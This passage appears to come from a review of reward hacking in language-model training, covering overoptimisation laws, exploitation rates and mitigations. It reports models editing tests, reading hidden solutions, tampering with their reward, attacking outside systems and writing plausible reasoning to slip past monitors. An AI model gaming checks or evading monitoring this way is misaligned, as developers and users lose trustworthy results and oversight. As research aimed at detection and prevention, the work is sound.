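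A trigger that never appears in the sample is less urgent, but still worth fixing if the model could discover it by reading the tests. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can usually block a loophole after finding it, but that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance. This is another reason to keep the test files where the model can neither read nor change them.

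## Watching a training run and changing the reward

A search for loopholes before training will miss some, so the designer also has to compare the reward with a held-out measure throughout the run. Both rise while training is working. Once the model starts to exploit a loophole, the reward keeps rising while the held-out measure levels off or falls.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave a formula for this pattern. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those choices. They then trained a language model to score highly on one of the small reward models and used the large one, which they called the gold model, to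 measure how good the answers really were.

They plotted the gold score against the distance between the trained model and its starting version. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives output $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model does. If the starting model gave an answer one time in 100 and the trained model always gives it, the trained model has moved ln 100, or about 4.6.

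If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant α sets how fast the gold score improves, and β sets how quickly exploitation cancels the improvement. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it reaches 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and falls back to its starting value at 7.4, while the small reward model's score keeps rising.

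Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training. The model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and confirmed it at 60,000. Larger reward models withstood optimization better, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

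Some methods train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the true measure.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If training may move the model a distance $K$ (the divergence itself, not its square root) and the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, the best achievable gain is roughly

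$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where σ is how much the true quality of answers varies and $p$ is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given question. The distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. If $p$ is 1, 10,000 comparisons support a distance of about 9.2, and doubling that to 18.4 takes 100 million. The gain then rises by only 41 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results. More data of the same kind is thus a slow way to make a reward safe to push harder.

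### Why the true value turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn with geometry. In a small environment, the possible policies, plotted by how often they take each action, fill a solid with flat sides. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, each reward rises fastest in one direction. Training starts with a policy inside the solid and moves it in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true value rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the solid, beyond which no policy exists, and moves along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true value.

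Suppose two numbers describe a bug-repair policy, the amount of genuine repair $x$ and the amount of test-specific code $y$. The proxy is $x + y$ and the true value is $x - 0.5y$. Starting from (0, 0), training raises both numbers equally until the policy reaches (1, 1), where the true value is 0.5. The model isn't capable enough to push $x$ past 1, so from then on only $y$ can grow. By (1, 3) the proxy has doubled from 2 to 4, but the true value has dropped to −0.5, below its starting value of 0.

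Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such drops occur in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so a flawed reward often does no visible harm. The risk grows with the angle between the two rewards and with how strongly training optimizes the proxy.

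### Rewards with extreme errors

A checker's largest errors also affect how well a limit on distance protects against them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose extreme values become exponentially rare, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but less so.

Suppose a policy behaves like the starting model, except that with probability $10/t$ it produces an output whose reward is about $t$. Its average reward goes up by about 10 whatever $t$ is. If the starting model produces such outputs with probability $q$, the policy's distance from the starting model is roughly $(10/t)\ln\frac{10/t}{q}$.

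| Extreme reward $t$ | How often the policy earns it | Distance, heavy tail ($q = 1/t^2$) | Distance, light tail ($q = e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00016 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in reward, or a gain of 1,000 or a million, for almost no distance. The reward can grow without limit while usefulness stays at the starting level, because nearly every output is one the starting model would have written. A penalty on distance stays small throughout. With a light tail, the distance doesn't shrink, and if the errors are also independent of usefulness, the best policy becomes more and more useful as the penalty weakens.

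The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. When Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that one of the models scored too highly. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward while moving a distance of about 13. Capping the reward rules out unlimited growth, so the bug-repair reward, which never exceeds 1, can't fail this way. It can still be exploited in ordinary ways, since the checkers that accepted anything containing "python" also gave at most 1.

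### When the two measures parted

Gupta and Joshi collect several recent runs in which researchers tracked both the reward and the true result.

| Checker | What the model learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no AI judge, mathematics | Mostly empty answers, in five of ten runs | Within about 170 steps |
| A program that checks answers to logic puzzles | Listing answers instead of finding the rule | From about step 250 |
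| A fine-tuned AI judge, mathematics | Answers the judge overrated | Near step 450 |

In the logic puzzles, the true score stalled while the reward kept rising, and with the fine-tuned judge it fell. A step is a different amount of training in each study, so these numbers can't be used to predict when this will happen in another run. Measuring often still seems worthwhile, because a designer who checked every 200 steps could have missed the whole change in the logic puzzles.

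Two easily measured signals, a model's distance from its starting point and the length of its written reasoning, don't work as substitutes for a held-out measure in detecting exploitation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained pairs of models on the same problems, one with a loophole and one without. For some mathematics problems, the loophole was the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. Both signals changed in much the same way whether or not the model had a loophole.

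Wang and colleagues got better results by measuring effort. They cut the model's reasoning short at various points, made it answer immediately, and recorded the average reward. A model that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning to get the answer, while one that copies the ID number can answer almost at once. In one mathematics test, the method scored near a perfect 1.0 at identifying exploiting responses, on a scale (F1) that counts both misses and false alarms. An AI monitor that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7, partly because the model wrote plausible working and switched to the copied answer at the end. On code, the method scored 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The method only works if the loophole takes less work than the task and the model writes out its reasoning, which one small model stopped doing.

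### How often current models exploit loopholes

Models also exploit loopholes after training. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* (2025) describes how CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, searched the logs of its past tests for such cases. A language model flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each attempted once, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests but clearly would not have fixed the bug. OpenAI's o3 passed two by finding a later version of the software that already contained the fix. The search found no successes of either kind by GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.

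CAISI also checked 40 cybersecurity puzzles from past competitions and confirmed that GPT-5 used a published solution in three cases and o3 in one. Failed attempts were far more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, but no guess was right.

According to NIST, METR has seen models alter tests or scoring code and access stored answers during software and AI research tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats METR's reported cases as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

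Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant the loopholes themselves so that they don't need a judge. The models play text games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a small set of files. Some files hold a hidden solution, the opponent's instructions or a bug in the game's code, and a program records whether the model uses them. Each of 12 models played 21 games, with five sequences of three rounds for each game. A sequence counts as a hack if the model used a loophole in any round.

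Averaged over four types of loophole, the exploitation rate was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's average is a poor guide to its rate on any one loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions but exploited the planted bugs in 28 percent of sequences. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of sequences and the hidden solutions in 10 percent. In separate experiments with five models, most exploited loopholes more often as the games got harder. In a longer test of three of them, a model that had used a loophole once almost always used it again.

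The highest rates of reward hacking come from tasks that a model cannot pass without cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used 103 transcripts of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B attempting programming tasks, many with deliberately scrambled tests. Of these transcripts, 42 ended in a successful hack.

| Source | Tasks | How it identified exploitation | Result |
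|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 498 real bugs | AI search, then human review | 0 to 5 tasks per model |
| A study in Gupta and Joshi's survey | Tool use graded by scripts | Not comparable with the others | 0 to 22.3% across 13 models |
| Roth and colleagues | 21 games with planted loopholes | Automatic record | 8.5 to 28.5% of sequences across 12 models |
| Meek and colleagues | Programming, often with impossible tests | AI labels calibrated against human ones | 42 of 103 transcripts |

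Averaging these figures would be meaningless, and Ulurmak and Kurban decline to pool results whose protocols measure different things. CAISI counts only successes, while Roth and colleagues count any reading of a hidden file, even if it doesn't help. CAISI's AI search can miss cases that an automatic record would catch. The units also differ. A model that exploited a loophole in 6 percent of rounds, independently each time, would do so at least once in 17 percent of three-round sequences. Most importantly, the rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, because tasks differ in how many loopholes they have and how easy those are to find.

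The main evidence about models released later in 2026 is a series of incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. These incidents show what the models can do, but we can't estimate how often they do it without knowing how many runs were uneventful.

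### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to exploit a test might also become less trustworthy in general. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues) reported this effect. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

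Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They compared each model with a version trained the same way but without working cheats. When knowledge of the cheats came from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did.

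| Model and run | Overall misaligned responses | Willing to frame a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase comes from one evaluation, the scenario about framing a colleague. The increase was statistically clear for the 32-billion-parameter model but less clear for the smaller one, because the comparison version had also drifted towards misbehaviour. In another variant, which combined the documents with instructions describing the cheats, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their models consistently learned to reward hack, but that this did not consistently spread to other misbehaviour.

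The invented documents are a second possible cause. They raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own models. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog had earlier described how documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat can make it cheat more or less. Other researchers have had trouble getting past the first stage. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts with Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models learned to exploit loopholes very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for some.

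The strongest evidence that exploiting rewards spreads to other misbehaviour comes from a larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems to obtain answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

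The model appeared aligned when an evaluation had no evident grader, or no opportunity for misconduct that would be rewarded. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, sabotaged research, or interest in reward beyond the current task. But the model's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. That is a counterexample to the claim that training never produces a model that pursues reward, though Turner's essay claimed only that we shouldn't assume it does.

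Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible contributor to the real incidents of 2026. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its own assessment. The studies show that spread can be severe, but it varies so much between models that nobody can yet predict its size from the amount of cheating. Spread is also hard to detect, since ordinary evaluations of the Opus-sized model revealed little.

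### Stopping early

Once the two measures diverge, the simplest response is to end the run and keep the version from just before. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so it can be used without a held-out measure. The rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the two-coordinate example, the angle is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 0.95 of the steepest gain. The proxy climbs at the full rate on the first stretch but at only 0.71 of that rate along the side of the solid, so the rule stops training at (1, 1), where the true value peaks.

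In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of that reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. The rule also requires a value for θ, which nobody knows for a language model that repairs bugs.

A designer with a held-out measure can stop at its peak instead, which wastes less. But exploitation doesn't always develop smoothly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model's first attempts to tamper with its evaluator failed and died away before later ones succeeded, so a period without attempts doesn't prove that the danger has passed. Also, if the designer picks the best of many saved versions by its held-out score, that score will be slightly too high, so the chosen version needs a final test on fresh tasks.

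### Penalising distance

Many training runs subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. It costs little to add and works without anyone knowing what the loophole is. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. At any given distance, runs with the penalty earned more from the small reward model but did no better on the gold score. (They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.)

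The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, honest and exploiting models moved away from their starting point at similar rates, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit would have held back honest learning too. Golechha and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, including zero, and their models learned to cheat under most of them. The strongest penalty also made their 32-billion-parameter model more likely to write reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then cheat anyway, which makes the cheating harder for a monitor to catch.

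A distance penalty is most useful when the learned reward model is accurate near the starting model and unreliable further away. It does much less against a loophole that the starting model already comes close to using.

### Closing the gap

When the designer can see what the model is exploiting, the direct remedy is to stop rewarding the exploit. This can work completely. CAISI found models editing the tests on SWE-bench Verified, with o4-mini doing so most often (eight cases). None of the edits succeeded, because the grader restores the original tests before scoring.

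But each repair closes only one loophole. Dharna and colleagues' collection includes a case from the strategy game StarCraft, in which some units have shields that recharge. A reward for damaging them can be collected repeatedly, like the points from the reappearing targets in the boat race. After the researchers closed the shield loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself. Training still pushed them to raise the reward as strongly as before, and the next easiest way to do so was outside the game's rules.

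Correcting for a known bias can also disappoint. Preference-trained models tend to write longer and longer answers, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examines a correction for length. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but quality still declined, and the decline may even have been worse.

After closing a loophole in the reward, the designer should restart training from a checkpoint saved before the model began exploiting it. A model trained for hundreds of steps on an exploit may have lost other skills, and it will keep producing variations of the exploit. The designer must also keep tracking the held-out measure during the new run, since the fix may have opened another loophole.

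### Strengthening the checker

A better checker can remove many loopholes at once, including ones nobody has found. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Plesner and colleagues in which training levelled off at a score of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the checker, but reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Fixing wrongful rejections also helps, though less. In another study, it raised the final result from 51.82 to 54.46.

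The type of checker matters as well as its size. Judges that write out their verdicts accepted simple nonsense patterns in up to 77.9 percent of cases, while models that output only a score resisted them. When researchers trained a model against a fine-tuned judge of each type, it learned to exploit only the judge that wrote out its verdicts. More detailed checking can also make a model worse. When one team used another model's scores for individual reasoning steps as the reward, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.11 to 31.16 percent.

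The checker uses computing time on every attempt and often takes human time to build. For bug repair, better tests are usually most worth the effort, followed by checking the command log against the model's report.

### Changing the instructions

Telling a model not to cheat takes almost no effort. Roth and colleagues tested five models with ordinary game rules, with an instruction to follow the rules strictly, and with an explicit ban on hacking. All five exploited loopholes less as the wording got stricter, but even the ban didn't bring the rate to zero. Meek and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a longer list of principles against reward hacking, which also worked well, though they expect such instructions to work less well in very long tasks. They also had success with a method that intervenes only some of the time, limiting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with hacking.

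A ban on cheating is much less effective when cheating is still rewarded. In one set-up, Golechha and colleagues described the cheats in the instructions and asked the model not to use them, but cheating still earned the reward. All four models learned to cheat.

Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable for this task. The model still learns to exploit it, but doing so no longer goes against its instructions, so training is less likely to reinforce a general disregard for instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this largely prevented the exploit from leading to other misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own training environments, monitor transcripts, and use inoculation prompting as a backstop for the reward hacking they fail to catch.

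Inoculation protects against cheating spreading into other bad behavior, but the model still knows how to cheat, and the method does nothing to improve its patches. The protection may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment in place but hidden except in particular contexts. A model that behaves well under its normal instructions might then misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. To check for this, the designer can run the same evaluations with the training instructions, with ordinary instructions and with none, and compare the results.
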